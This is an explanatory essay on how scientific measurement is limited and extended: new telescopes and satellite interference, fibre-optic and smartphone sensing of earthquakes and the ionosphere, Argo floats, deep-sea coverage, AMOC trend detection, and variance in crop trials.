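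The Deep Synoptic Array's schedule already looks tight. In June 2026, *How one new telescope is going to change astronomy forever* (Howlett, 2026) described construction as about to start. Days later, *El radiotelescopio más avanzado del mundo revolucionará la exploración del universo* (Infobae, 2026) gave 2027 as the starting date, with permits still in progress.

Lazuli will test whether a large space telescope can be built quickly. *Former CEO of Google spearheads 4 next-gen telescopes* reports that its director, Pete Klupar, promised at the announcement to finish it in three years "for a ridiculously low price". Roy and colleagues allow three to five years from the start of detailed planning. In June 2026 its contractor, RTX (2026), expected to deliver the telescope in 2028, and in October *27 Exoplanet Targets for the World's First Private Space Telescope* (Gough, 2026) still gave 2029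 as the launch date. Roy and colleagues trace the first concept to 2020, so the time from concept to launch would be at least nine years, compared with 16 for Roman. The hard part, assembly and testing, is still to come, and Webb and Roman both had hardware faults at that stage.

Schmidt Sciences has not published the cost, but Universe Today's *Can Philanthropy Fast-Track a Flagship Telescope?* puts it at $500 million. Lazuli weighs about as much as Roman, so it would cost roughly an eighth as much per kilogram, although the two totals may not cover the same things. The saving would have to come mainly from using existing parts (up to 80% of the telescope, according to Universe Today), keeping the instruments simple and accepting a higher risk of failure, because cheap launch can account for very little of it. But cheap launch matters more once the spacecraft is cheap. If a $70 million Falcon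 9 could carry Lazuli, launch would take up 14% of the budget.

Government programmes helped to make this speed possible. Schmidt Sciences ordered infrared detectors for Lazuli from the same family as Roman's, which NASA spent years developing (*Order Placed for Advanced Detectors for the Lazuli Space Observatory*). Scientific American's *The First-Ever Private Space Telescope Could Launch before Decade’s End* reports that some astronomers worry private money will encourage further cuts to public funding. If it does, later private telescopes might have fewer proven technologies to borrow.

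### Satellite trails and radio noise

Cheap launch also puts more satellites in the way of telescopes. Starlink alone has more than 11,000. They reflect sunlight and leave bright trails across astronomical images, mostly after dusk and before dawn, when the ground is dark but satellites a few hundred kilometres up are still in sunlight. Higher satellites stay lit for longer. *Analytical simulations of the effect of satellite constellations* (Bassa, Hainaut and Galadí-Enríquez, 2021) found that higher satellites interfere more with observations, especially those made by telescopes with a wide field of view.

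Counts of affected images can overstate the harm from satellite trails, because each trail covers few pixels. At the Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey telescope in California, the share of twilight images with trails rose from under 0.5% to 18% between 2019 and 2021, according to *Impact of Satellite Constellations on Observations with the 80-cm Telescope* (2026). *Contamination of spectroscopic observations by satellite constellations* (2024) cites an estimate that even with 42,000 Starlink satellites and about four trails in each twilight image, that telescope would lose only a fraction of a per cent of its data.

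The Rubin Observatory is more vulnerable because its camera is so sensitive. *A Report to ESO Council on the Impact of Satellite Constellations* (2021) reports that a satellite brighter than about magnitude 7 (just too faint for the naked eye) creates false images that can ruin a quarter of the camera's picture. *Systematic non-compliance of satellite megaconstellations with IAU brightness limits* (2026) uses measured satellite traffic to predict a trail in about one in three of Rubin's twilight exposures. Astronomers use twilight to search for asteroids that orbit closer to the Sun than the Earth does, so they cannot avoid the trails by waiting until midnight.

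Spectra are harder to repair than images. A satellite that crosses the slit of a spectrograph adds its own spectrum, mostly reflected sunlight, to the target's. It leaves no visible trail to remove, and an astronomer may not notice the contamination.

Satellites also leave trails in images from telescopes in low orbit. *Satellite Streaks in HETDEX* (2026) cites measurements showing trails in 73.3% of exposures from SPHEREx, NASA's small infrared telescope. It also cites a forecast that proposed constellations would affect more than a third of Hubble's exposures and over 96% of those from some newer space telescopes. Webb and Roman are far enough away to avoid the problem, but a distant telescope costs more to launch.

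Hainaut (2026), in *Large or bright satellite constellations*, simulates the million satellites that SpaceX has proposed as data centres in orbit and finds that their trails would affect most long exposures taken by telescopes on the ground. *The Impact of Artificial Space Objects on Optical Astronomy* (2026), which draws on 32 million brightness measurements from 2025, reaches the same conclusion. Hainaut also considers the diffuse glow that so many satellites would add to the sky. Software cannot mask this glow because it covers the whole image. For faint objects, a sky 10% brighter requires 10% more observing time.

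Satellite operators have tried dark coatings and sunshades, and astronomers can mask trails or point their telescopes away from predicted crossings, but these measures have not been enough so far. *Systematic non-compliance* finds that most satellites in low orbit exceed the brightness limits set by the International Astronomical Union, and Bassa and colleagues conclude that no single measure will work for every instrument. Lower orbits shorten the hours when satellites are visible but make each satellite look brighter.

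Satellites interfere with radio telescopes through both the signals they transmit on purpose and radio leakage from their electronics. In 2024 astronomers using LOFAR, a European radio telescope, reported that newer Starlink satellites leaked up to 32 times more strongly than the first generation. SpaceX can steer its transmission beams away from a radio telescope as a satellite passes over, but only better shielding or a different design can reduce the leakage.

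## Phones, optical fibres and other sensors built for something else

Some of the fastest recent growth in measurement has come from hardware bought for other purposes. Telecom companies laid optical fibres to carry data, and phone makers installed motion sensors to rotate the screen. With the right software, seismologists can use both to detect earthquakes. Better analysis can therefore add measurement capacity without new instruments, which the simple weak-link model does not allow for. But the sensors are often noisy, and nobody placed them with science in mind.

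### Turning a cable into thousands of sensors

*Distributed acoustic sensing* (DAS) measures how an optical fibre stretches and shrinks as the ground around it moves. A device at one end, called an interrogator, sends short laser pulses down the glass. As ARDITI, a research agency in Madeira, explains, small variations in the glass's density scatter a little of the light back. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the arrival time t of each echo shows where it came from:

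distance = 200,000 km/s × t / 2.

An echo that returns after a tenth of a millisecond comes from 10 kilometres away.

When a seismic wave stretches the fibre, light from beyond the stretched section travels slightly further and returns at a different point in its wave cycle, or *phase*. According to *Overview of distributed acoustic sensing* (2025), the interrogator estimates strain, the fractional change in length, from differences in phase along the fibre. It compares light from two points a fixed distance apart, known as the gauge length. If the fibre between them lengthens by ΔL, the phase difference changes by roughly

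4π × n × ΔL / λ,

where n is the refractive index of the glass (about 1.47) and λ the wavelength of the laser, usually 1,550 nanometres. A strain of one part in a billion over 100 metres adds 100 nanometres, which shifts the phase by about a fifth of a cycle.

Reading a 100-kilometre cable every 10 metres gives 10,000 channels. Each pulse has to return from the far end before the next one leaves, or the echoes would overlap. Light takes a millisecond to make the 200-kilometre round trip, so the interrogator can send at most 1,000 pulses a second. That is fast enough to record vibrations of up to 500 hertz, more than most earthquake studies need.

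A cable at Ridgecrest, California, matches these figures almost exactly. Biondi, Tepp and colleagues (2025) connected it to the regional earthquake network, as they describe in *Real-time processing of distributed acoustic sensing data for earthquake monitoring operations*. They used a gauge length of 100 metres to reduce noise on distant channels. Neighbouring channels therefore share 90% of their fibre, and a 100-kilometre cable contains only 1,000 non-overlapping sections.

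The team streams 5,000 channels to its server, and a neural network searches all of them for arriving waves. It then passes on the arrival times from only 18 channels, about 5 kilometres apart, because thousands of nearly identical readings would unbalance a network of some 500 conventional sensors. When Biondi and colleagues wrote the paper, the sensor network was using eight channels.

### How fibre compares with seismometers

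At FORGE, a geothermal test site in Utah, researchers compared a fibre with conventional geophones (simple, rugged seismometers) in the same underground setting. *Low-magnitude Seismicity with a Downhole Distributed Acoustic Sensing Array* (2020) reports that the fibre recorded essentially every earthquake above magnitude −1.4, while the geophones did so above −1.7. Earthquakes typically become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so the geophones' complete record would contain about twice as many events. Even so, the fibre detected more earthquakes than the researchers had expected at the site.

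Fibre can match seismometers for some purposes. *Distributed Acoustic Sensing for Environmental Monitoring, and Newtonian Noise Mitigation* (2025) tested whether it could help gravitational-wave detectors, which have to subtract the faint gravitational pull of moving ground. Between 3 and 20 hertz, the fibre's readings had a correlation above 0.8 with those from seismometers beside it. Fibre and geophones did equally well when the researchers used each to predict and cancel the noise in a seismometer, leaving a residual factor of 0.11 at 20 hertz.

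A fibre misses many small earthquakes at longer range. *Seismic Arrival-time Picking on Distributed Acoustic Sensing Data using Semi-supervised Learning* (2023) found that a fibre array at Long Valley, California, could detect small events nearby and most earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more within 100 kilometres. Researchers testing a cable off the Californian coast likewise expected the signals of small, distant earthquakes to be too weak to detect (*Long-term marine acoustic and seismic monitoring using distributed acoustic sensing*, 2026). Locating earthquakes from a cable alone is also difficult. Waves from either side of a straight cable can reach it in the same order, so the arrival times fit two places. Adding data from ordinary seismometers made the earthquake locations from the offshore cable more stable.

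Sometimes having many channels makes up for the noise in each one. Shen and Wu (2023), in *Potential of Ocean Bottom Distributed Acoustic Sensing for Seismic Ocean Thermometry*, use sound from repeating earthquakes to track sea temperature, since sound travels faster in warmer water. With a dense fibre array, they could use small earthquakes whose signals would have been too noisy on a single seismometer in the same place.

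Fibre is harder to use for measuring how strongly the ground moved. The strain depends on the speed of the wave as well as on the motion of the ground:

strain ≈ ground velocity / apparent wave speed along the cable.

The same shaking therefore produces a larger signal when the wave is slow. This is one reason recording quality varied dramatically along the three Mediterranean cables studied in *On the Detection Capabilities of Underwater Distributed Acoustic Sensing*. The fibre also has to move with the ground. *Distributed dynamic strain sensing of very long period and long period events* describes a telecom cable that lies loose on the sandy seabed off the Italian island of Vulcano. Noise was large beyond 20 kilometres, so the team recorded only the first 16 of the cable's 40 kilometres.

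At Ridgecrest, Biondi and colleagues left out the poorly attached sections and the loops of spare fibre, which reduced the useful length to 80 kilometres. They do not yet send the network the strength of the signal, because they are unsure how well the fibre moves with the ground and whether it can record very strong shaking. The cable therefore helps the network time seismic waves but not estimate magnitudes.

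### Cables that cross the sea

Fibre is most valuable where seismometers are scarce, as they are on the seafloor, which covers two-thirds of the planet. *Distributed sensing of microseisms and teleseisms with submarine dark fibers* reports that sensitive ocean-bottom seismometers are expensive and run for at most about two years before their batteries fail. Telecom cables already cross many parts of the seafloor. Sladen, Rivet and colleagues used a 41.5-kilometre cable off Toulon to record a magnitude 1.9 earthquake 100 kilometres away (*Distributed sensing of earthquakes and ocean-solid Earth interactions on seafloor telecom cables*, 2019).

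Standard DAS does not work across an ocean because the scattered light becomes too faint after about 100 kilometres, and the amplifiers in long cables usually block light travelling backwards. Researchers can instead measure the light that arrives at the far end. Pressure and bending change its *polarisation*, the orientation of its oscillation, which telecom receivers already track to decode data. *Sensing with submarine optical cables* (Mecozzi, 2024) shows that measuring polarisation has an advantage over measuring phase for vibrations slower than one cycle per second, and identifies earthquakes, sea swell and tides in the records of a transoceanic cable.

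The drawback is that this method adds up every disturbance along the route, so the cable behaves like a single, very long sensor. During the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye, researchers recorded polarisation on a Mediterranean cable about 2,300 kilometres long. *Path-Integrated Polarization Rotation Signatures in Subsea Networks* (2026) calls the result a "compressed projection" of the direction of the waves, the shape of the cable's route and its contact with the seabed. Mecozzi proposes comparing neighbouring wavelength channels to narrow down where an earthquake happened.

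Japan's DONET, a network of seismometers cabled to the sea floor, is an example of what purpose-built equipment can do. *Earthquake detection capacity of the Dense Oceanfloor Network system* (2023) finds that where DONET's stations are dense, it records essentially all earthquakes down to magnitudes below 1. Because the network has so few stations, the failure of one raises the detection threshold nearby by about one magnitude unit.

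### Phones as earthquake alarms

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts system uses more than two billion phones. When a phone that has been lying still detects the first, faster waves of an earthquake, it sends a signal and its rough location to a server. The server checks whether many phones in the area are shaking in the same way, estimates the earthquake's location and size, and sends warnings ahead of the slower, more destructive waves.

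Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones*, report that over three years Android's earthquake alert system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month, with magnitudes from 1.9 to 7.8. It sent warnings for about 60 a month, all of magnitude 4.5 or more. Among users who gave feedback, 36% received the alert before the shaking, 28% during it and 23% afterwards. Google has since extended the service from 98 countries and regions to more than 200, according to Kerns (2026) in *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter*.

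Live Science's *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones into a global earthquake warning system* reports that only three of the 1,279 alerts the system had issued by March 2024 were false. Thunderstorms set off two of them, and the third came from a mass notification that made many phones vibrate at once. In early 2025 the system woke people in Brazil with a warning of a magnitude 5.5 earthquake that never happened, and Google switched off the service there.

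The worst failure was in Türkiye in February 2023. BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that the system estimated the first earthquake at magnitude 4.5 to 4.9. Its actual magnitude was 7.8, which means it released more than 20,000 times as much energy as estimated. Ten million people could have received the loudest alert, some with up to 35 seconds' warning, but Google sent only 469. A simulation of the same earthquake with a revised algorithm produced 10 million of these alerts, though this was an easier test because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong.

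A harder test of phone-based alerts came in June 2026, when earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck Venezuela 39 seconds apart. The country has no national warning system. Google's alerts reached 11.4 million people, and nearly 1.4 million of the alerts were of the loudest kind, according to The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela's quakes* (2026). People near the epicentre had little or no warning. More phones could not change that much, because the damaging waves arrive there almost at once. The earthquakes had killed at least 2,295 people as of 3 July, according to EMSC's *Mw 7.2 and Mw 7.5 VENEZUELA on June 24th 2026* (2026).

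Most of these performance figures come from Google, which reports in *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) that the median error of its first magnitude estimate has fallen from 0.50 to 0.25, similar to that of established networks. Errors on the rare giant earthquakes, which matter most, have little effect on that median.

### Mapping the ionosphere with noisy receivers

Phones have also produced a more conventional scientific measurement. The ionosphere, a layer of electrically charged gas that begins about 50 kilometres up, delays signals from navigation satellites by

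delay = 40.3 × E / (c × f²),

where E is the number of electrons per square metre along the signal's path, c the speed of light and f the frequency in hertz. Lower frequencies are delayed more, so a phone that receives two frequencies can work out E from the difference between their arrival times.

In *Mapping the ionosphere with millions of phones*, Smith, Kast and colleagues (2024) used data from about 40 million phones a day to measure the ionosphere's total electron content. This is expressed in TEC units (TECU) of 10¹⁶ electrons per square metre, and seldom exceeds 200 TECU. A single phone reading had a typical error of about 70 TECU, more than 30 times that of a raw reading from a permanent monitoring station. Averaging independent readings divides the error by the square root of their number, so 1,000 phone readings would reduce it to about 2.2 TECU, roughly the error of one raw station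 reading. But stations can reduce their error to about 0.2 TECU with a smoothing method that is unreliable on phones. Matching that by averaging would take some 120,000 phone readings, even if they shared no bias.

Each phone has its own bias, because its electronics delay the two frequencies by different amounts. This bias is the same for every satellite the phone receives, but the number of electrons varies with direction, and other phones receive signals through the same patches of sky. Smith and colleagues could therefore solve for the biases and the map together, using data from 100,000 to 500,000 phones in each ten-minute window.

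The results correlated with station measurements at 0.94 and averaged 3.4 TECU lower. Stations alone covered 14% of the ionosphere, measured by place and minute, and adding phones raised this to 28%. Over South Asia, data from around 32,000 phones showed bubbles of thin gas that the 18 available stations had missed, and a passing satellite confirmed a dip in density. The study used only readings taken between 5 a.m. and 10 p.m. local time.

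### Sensors in homes and gardens

Hobby seismometers cost a few hundred dollars and typically combine a small geophone with a cheap computer. They respond weakly to slow vibrations, so analysts boost the slow part of the signal by a known amount, which works unless electronic noise is stronger than the signal. The instruments also record footsteps and washing machines, so analysts reduce false detections by accepting an event only when several stations record it. After Haiti's 2021 earthquake, seismologists used such instruments in people's homes to study the aftershocks.

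Private weather stations often read too warm when the sun heats their casing, and rain gauges beside a wall can collect too little. Weather services compare each station with its neighbours and discard readings that differ too much. Norway's weather service uses private stations checked this way to improve its local temperature forecasts. The comparison fails when most of the neighbours are wrong in the same way, as they may be on a sunny afternoon, so weather services still need some properly sited official thermometers.

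Low-cost air-quality sensors shine a laser through the air and estimate the mass of fine particles from the scattered light. Humidity makes particles swell, so the sensors tend to read too high. For PurpleAir, a widely used brand, the US Environmental Protection Agency developed a correction by placing sensors beside its reference monitors:

corrected value = 0.524 × raw value − 0.0862 × relative humidity + 5.75,

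with particles in micrograms per cubic metre and humidity in per cent. At 50% humidity, a raw reading of 50 becomes about 28. The correction depends on the kind of particle, and it can go out of date as dust collects inside the sensor.

### Where the added density helps

Dense networks of cheap sensors are best at showing where something happened and how it varied from place to place. They can follow smoke through a city, locate aftershocks beneath a cable or map a bubble in the ionosphere. In these cases, nearby readings differ greatly, and an error that all the sensors share matters little.

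Slow changes are much harder to measure this way. Smith and colleagues can recalculate each phone's bias every ten minutes, but a study of 30-year trends would have to account for people replacing their phones many times. Shen and Wu warn that a cable's response to sound may also shift over time, which could be mistaken for a change in ocean temperature. Fibres have another limit, which is that they respond mainly to stretching along their length, while a good seismometer records motion in three directions. Studies of how a distant fault moved therefore still depend on a few excellent instruments.

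Large areas also have no phones or cables. Richard Allen, who helped lead the Android study, told Physics World that phones can detect earthquakes wherever there are people, which leaves out most of the ocean floor. Sensing cables could cover some of it, but measuring the deep water above it still requires other instruments.

Researchers also need the owners' permission. The Vulcano team could use its cable because four of the telecom company TIM's twelve fibres were spare, although newer interrogators can share a fibre with ordinary traffic. Google holds the raw phone data and took more than two years to publish what had gone wrong in Türkiye. Harold Tobin, who directs a seismic network in the north-western United States, told the BBC that transparency about performance was "absolutely critical", and worried that some countries might rely on Google instead of building their own systems.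 Without independent stations, those countries would also find it harder to check how well the phones had performed.

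## Why the deep ocean remains undersampled

Phones and seismic cables reveal little about the deep ocean. Most measurements of the ocean's interior now come from Argo, an international fleet of about 4,000 drifting robotic floats. Each float adjusts its depth by pumping oil into or out of an external bladder, which changes its volume but not its weight. A standard float drifts at about 1,000 metres for most of its cycle, sinks to 2,000 metres, and measures temperature, salinity and pressure on the way up. At the surface it fixes its position, sends its data by satellite and sinks again. According to the European poster *Argo floats*, a cycle typically takes ten days.

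The ocean covers about 360 million square kilometres, so each float has to represent

360,000,000 km² / 4,000 = 90,000 km²,

which is roughly the area of Portugal. That area gets one set of measurements, called a profile, every ten days. The average spacing is 300 kilometres, while ocean eddies, the rotating currents that resemble storms in the atmosphere, are often about 100 kilometres wide. A whole eddy can therefore pass between floats without any of them recording it. Reducing the spacing to 100 kilometres would take nine times as many floats, or 36,000. The fleet passed 3,000 in 2007, so it has grown by only about a third in nearly two decades.

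The existing fleet is still a big improvement on ships. *Argo at a Crossroads* (Dove, Forget and colleagues, 2026) reports that Argo has collected more than three million profiles in 25 years. A standard profile costs less than $250, compared with more than $10,000 for one from a ship.

### Pressure, batteries and silence

Seawater absorbs radio waves and light, so satellites can observe only the surface or, at best, the upper tens of metres. A submerged float cannot transmit data to satellites or receive their navigation signals. Sound travels much further through water, but sending data by sound is slow and takes a lot of power.

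Pressure rises by about one atmosphere for every ten metres of depth, so an instrument housing has to withstand about 200 atmospheres at 2,000 metres and 600 at 6,000 metres. Floats also run on batteries that nobody recharges. If a float lasts five years, operators need 800 new ones a year to keep the fleet at 4,000, and ships have to carry many of them to remote places. Measuring from ships is slower. A winch that moves one metre of cable per second needs almost three hours to lower an instrument to 5,000 metres and bring it back.

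About half of the ocean's water lies below 2,000 metres, out of reach of standard floats. Argo's full design calls for 2,500 standard floats, 1,200 deep floats that can reach as far as 6,000 metres, and 1,000 floats that also carry biological and chemical sensors, such as those for oxygen, nitrate and acidity. The Observations Coordination Group, which oversees ocean observing networks, puts the deep fleet at about 20% of its planned density, or roughly 240 floats, and the biological and chemical fleet at about 50%, or roughly 500. On average, each deep float covers about 1.5 million square kilometres, an area nearly the size of Mongolia.

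The archive is even more lopsided. NOAA's *AOML US Argo DAC Monthly Metrics* (2026) lists about 1.76 million standard profiles at the American data centre and 43,000 deep ones, a ratio of about 40 to 1.

### How much of the seafloor anyone has seen

Cameras have covered far less of the deep ocean than floats have. *How little we've seen* (Bell, Johannes and colleagues, 2025) collects records of 43,681 dives below 200 metres since 1958 by crewed submersibles, remotely operated vehicles, towed cameras, stationary landers and other equipment. It uses two methods to estimate the area seen.

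For the first estimate, they measured the tracks of several vehicles, assumed that each camera saw a strip 10 to 20 metres wide, and multiplied the average area per dive by the number of dives. After removing overlaps, they got at most 2,130 square kilometres. For the second, they used the time that nine vehicles had spent on the bottom, with assumed speeds and a 10-metre strip. This gave an average of 2.9 square kilometres per vehicle per year. Assuming that 20 vehicles had operated throughout the period,

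2.9 × 20 × 66 years ≈ 3,800 km².

The deep seafloor covers about 336 million square kilometres, so people have seen between 0.0006% and 0.001% of it.

The two methods agree less well than these totals suggest. Both assume the same 10-metre strip, but for the submersible *Alvin* the first gives at least 0.143 square kilometres per dive and the second about 0.07. Bell and colleagues also lacked many military and commercial records, but they point out that even if the true area were ten times larger, it would still be only about 0.01 per cent.

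The choice of sites may be a bigger problem than the small area covered. By the square-root rule, 44,000 dives would describe the typical seafloor quite well if their locations were random, but about 65% took place within 200 nautical miles of the United States, Japan or New Zealand, and nearly half of all canyon dives went to a single canyon off California. Three-quarters of the ocean is between 2,000 and 6,000 metres deep, but in the 2010s only a quarter of dives went below 2,000 metres.

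Bell and colleagues calculate that 1,000 vehicles working at today's pace would need more than 100,000 years to observe the whole deep seafloor once. They suggest choosing a set of sites that would give the first representative picture. This would take far less work, and AI could help with the planning, but a representative sample could still miss rare habitats such as hydrothermal vents, which cover an estimated 50 square kilometres in total.

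Mapping the shape of the seafloor is easier, because a ship can do it with sonar as it moves. Seabed 2030 (2026), an international mapping project, reports that 28.7% of the ocean floor has been mapped, up from 27.3% a year earlier, a gain of almost five million square kilometres. At that rate, mapping the remaining 258 million square kilometres would take about 50 years, although some of the recent gain came from organisations sharing surveys they already had. An area can also be mapped without anyone having seen it. In deep water, a modern map may have one depth value for every few hundred metres, which is enough to show a volcano but not a coral.

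### Twenty years of the Atlantic overturning

More floats and ships can fill gaps in spatial coverage, but some questions, such as whether the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) is weakening, need a long record from one place. The AMOC carries warm water north near the surface and returns cold water south at depth. Climate models predict that it will weaken as the planet warms, which would affect temperatures and rainfall around the Atlantic.

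Since April 2004, a line of moored instruments called RAPID has monitored Atlantic circulation at about 26°N, between Florida and Africa. The instruments record temperature and salinity, which determine the water's density. Because the Earth rotates, researchers can use the difference in density between the two sides of the ocean to calculate how the flow between them changes with depth. They combine this with measurements of the Florida Current and estimates of wind-driven flow.

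*Signal and Noise in the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation at 26°N* (McCarthy, Hug and colleagues, 2025) reports an average flow of 17 sverdrups (Sv), where one sverdrup is a million cubic metres per second. Between 2004 and 2023, the flow weakened by 1.0 Sv per decade, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.4 to 1.6. Ten-day values ranged from −4.3 to 32.3 Sv. The flow fell sharply in the first eight years, recovered until about 2018, and then weakened again.

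The value of a longer record follows from the formula for the uncertainty of a straight-line trend. With N independent measurements spread evenly over a time T, each varying by a typical amount σ,

error of the trend = σ × √12 / (T × √N).

Doubling the length of a record doubles both T and N, which reduces the error by a factor of 2.8. The table applies this to RAPID's monthly variation of 2.8 Sv. McCarthy and colleagues found that monthly values can be treated as independent.

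| Length of record | 90% uncertainty in the trend (computed) |
|---|---|
| 8 years | ± 2.0 Sv per decade |
| 19 years | ± 0.6 Sv per decade |
| 30 years | ± 0.3 Sv per decade |
| 40 years | ± 0.2 Sv per decade |

The 19-year figure matches the published interval. After eight years, the uncertainty was twice the trend researchers now report. Extra moorings would have helped little, because most of that uncertainty came from real changes in the ocean, which a perfect instrument would also record.

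The formula also leaves out natural swings that last for decades, which could cause a real decline without greenhouse gases contributing. National Oceanography Centre's *Latest RAPID data charts the weakening trend in the AMOC* (2025) quotes Ben Moat, who leads the centre's open ocean physics team, as saying that observations must continue until at least 2034 to distinguish natural swings from a decline caused by greenhouse gases. Lobelle, Beaulieu and Livina (2020) used climate models to estimate that detecting a long-term decline would take 14 to 42 years of data. The latest RAPID release, described in National Oceanography Centre's *Latest AMOC data continues to show a weakening trend* (2026), does not change the overall picture.

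McCarthy and colleagues set a more demanding test, which is when the total change will exceed twice the typical noise. The noise is 2.54 Sv and the trend about 0.107 Sv per year, so this takes

2 × 2.54 / 0.107 ≈ 47 years,

or until about 2052. They then removed the effect of wind, which adds a lot of noise but has little to do with the long-term change. This cut the noise by 30% and moved the date forward to 2042. Better analysis therefore saved ten years at almost no cost, but researchers still have 16 years to wait.

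RAPID's record can already rule out some possibilities. A collapse by mid-century would require a decline of about 5 Sv per decade, and the overall trend is much slower. Other evidence also points to weakening. ICCI's *Increasing Evidence of AMOC Weakening Across the North Atlantic* (2026) describes four mooring arrays that show a consistent decline on the western side of the ocean, though strengthening on the eastern side may offset part of it. *The balance of evidence indicates a slowing AMOC* (2026), by Stefan Rahmstorf, Levke Caesar and others, concludes that the overall evidence strongly supports a slowdown caused by global warming, with some uncertainty about its size and timing.

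### Measuring the deep from the surface

Other robots can fill some of the gaps. Gliders change their buoyancy as floats do, but they have wings and can steer. Most dive to about 1,000 metres and cover 20 to 25 kilometres a day, so one would take eight to ten months to cross the Atlantic at RAPID's latitude. Gliders are better suited to following a coastal current or an eddy. Uncrewed surface vessels can stay at sea for months on wind and solar power. They measure heat exchange between air and water, and larger ones can map the seafloor with sonar, but like ships they have to lower an instrument to measure deep water directly.

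Satellites cover almost the whole ocean, and radar altimeters measure the height of its surface to within a few centimetres. Height contains some information about the interior because water expands as it warms. In warm water the expansion is about two parts in 10,000 per degree, so heating the top 500 metres by 0.1 °C raises the surface by

500 m × 0.0002 × 0.1 = 1 cm.

If warming the top 500 metres of the ocean raises the sea surface by a centimetre, warming the top 1,000 metres by half as much raises it by the same amount. Altimeter measurements alone cannot distinguish between these cases, and changes in salinity and currents also affect the height.

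Machine learning can narrow down the possibilities. Researchers can train a neural network on places where a float surfaced while satellites were observing the same water, then use it to estimate profiles elsewhere. To test it fairly, they need to withhold all the data from some floats or years, because successive profiles from one float are often nearly identical. The method should work best in the upper ocean, where floats supply plenty of examples and the surface responds to what lies below. Below 2,000 metres, there are few profiles to train on. Much of that water also left the surface centuries ago, so today's surface contains little information about it.

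Researchers can test methods that infer deep flow from surface data by applying them to climate models, where the simulated flow is known at every depth. One such method estimates the strength of the AMOC from a patch of unusually cool water south of Greenland. RealClimate's *The AMOC is slowing, it’s stable, it’s slowing, no, yes, …* (2025), written by one of the method's developers, reports that it worked very well in 13 of 15 older models. Other researchers repeated the test with newer models and found larger errors. The developers reply that the newer models are flawed, because 23 of 24 underestimate the cooling that thermometers have recorded. The result depends on which models researchers trust, and deciding that requires observations of the real deep ocean.

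Estimates based on heat have the same difficulty. If the AMOC carries less heat north, the northern Atlantic should release less heat to the air. Antena 3's *Sateliții au detectat schimbări îngrijorătoare în Atlantic* reports that a study based on atmospheric reanalyses found no weakening between 1963 and 2017, while a newer study, still under peer review, adds satellite measurements and finds a 14% weakening over 30 years. In a social media post, Rahmstorf (2026) points to an analysis of 17 ocean reanalyses that found a weakening of about 15%. But many ocean reanalyses rely on Argo data for the interior, so they don't replace measurements there.

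Analysis has been more successful when it had at least a few deep measurements. McCarthy and colleagues found that temperature and salinity at a single point, 3,000 metres down on the western side of the Atlantic, capture about 60% of the slow change in the AMOC. They fitted this relationship to the same record they compared it with, so it still needs to be confirmed with later data. The method also requires very precise instruments, because a salinity change of only 0.004 shifts the estimate by 1 Sv. The target accuracy for salinity is 0.003.

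Further north, researchers combined data from moorings, Argo floats and an old series of ship measurements into a record called SCOTIA. According to Marine Technology News' *SAMS Oceanographic Array Will Aid Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation Observations* (2026), this extended direct observations there back ten years, to 2004. The extension was possible only because earlier researchers had kept measuring. The longer record shows no clear weakening at that latitude.

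### Paying for continuity

Argo is cheap for a large instrument. Dove and colleagues estimate that a profile with biological and chemical sensors costs $800 to $900. At these prices, the full design without its deep floats, meaning the standard, biological and chemical floats, would cost about $54 million a year. The $4.3 billion that NASA budgeted for the Roman telescope would pay for those floats for about 80 years.

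Argo's cost is modest, but its funding is not fully secure. The United States pays for half of the programme through research programmes at three agencies, with no dedicated long-term budget. The deep, biological and chemical fleets grew out of large pilot projects that Argo says relied on one-off research investments. Dove and colleagues, who are arguing for more support, warn that even flat funding could erode the network.

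Some new funding supports methods that need fewer instruments. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency awarded more than £11 million to the National Oceanography Centre, as part of an £81 million programme on climate tipping points. Marine Technology News' *NOC Secures £11M for Early Warning Systems* (2025) lists projects that will use AI to extract more information from existing ocean observations, turn undersea cables into sensors and test measurements from airships.

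If AI and robots made floats much cheaper, governments could fill Argo's geographical gaps within a few years. But a funding cut that stopped RAPID for five years would leave a permanent gap in its record, because nobody can measure past flow.

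## Crop trials and the length of the growing season

Crop researchers can plant whatever they want to compare, but most fields in temperate countries give one main harvest a year. In Germany, a new winter wheat variety goes through three years of official trials, according to *Breeding progress, environmental variation and correlation of winter wheat yield and quality*, which analyses results from about 60 sites. Yield depends on the variety's genes (its *genotype*), the soil and weather, and management such as irrigation and fertiliser. To separate these influences, researchers run *multi-environment trials*, growing the same varieties at many sites over several years.

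### More plots or more years

Genomes to Fields, a North American project, has tested maize in this way since 2014. *Structured multimodal deep learning improves genomic prediction in future environments* (Potze, van Eeuwijk and Athanasiadis, 2026) breaks down the variance in the project's yields up to 2021. Genotype accounted for 5.2%, and sites and years for 59.5%. Another 9.2% came from interactions, meaning that some varieties did better than others at particular sites or in particular years. The remaining 26.2% was unexplained variation between plots.

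A good site or a good year raises the yield of every variety there, so that effect cancels out when a breeder compares varieties grown side by side. The interactions and the plot noise do not. If the breeder grows each variety at S sites for Y years, with R plots per site each year, the variance of its average yield relative to the others is

V = V(site)/S + V(year)/Y + V(site and year)/(S × Y) + V(plot)/(S × Y × R).

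The four variances, from Potze and colleagues' figures, are 1.8, 1.4, 6.0 and 26.2 percent of the total. Adding sites or plots does not reduce the year term. The last column of the table gives the trial's accuracy, the correlation between a variety's average yield and its true genetic value. *Enhancing Genetic Gain through Genomic Selection* equates this with the square root of heritability, here √(5.2 / (5.2 + V)).

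| Trial, with two plots per site each year | Plots per variety | Site term | Year term | Site-and-year term | Plot term | V | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 site, 1 year | 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 6.0 | 13.1 | 22.3 | 0.43 |
| 10 sites, 1 year | 20 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 0.77 |
| 100 sites, 1 year | 200 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.87 |
| 10 sites, 3 years | 60 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.90 |

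A breeder learns more from 60 plots spread over three years than from 200 plots in one year. Even with unlimited plots, a one-year trial would reach an accuracy of only 0.89.

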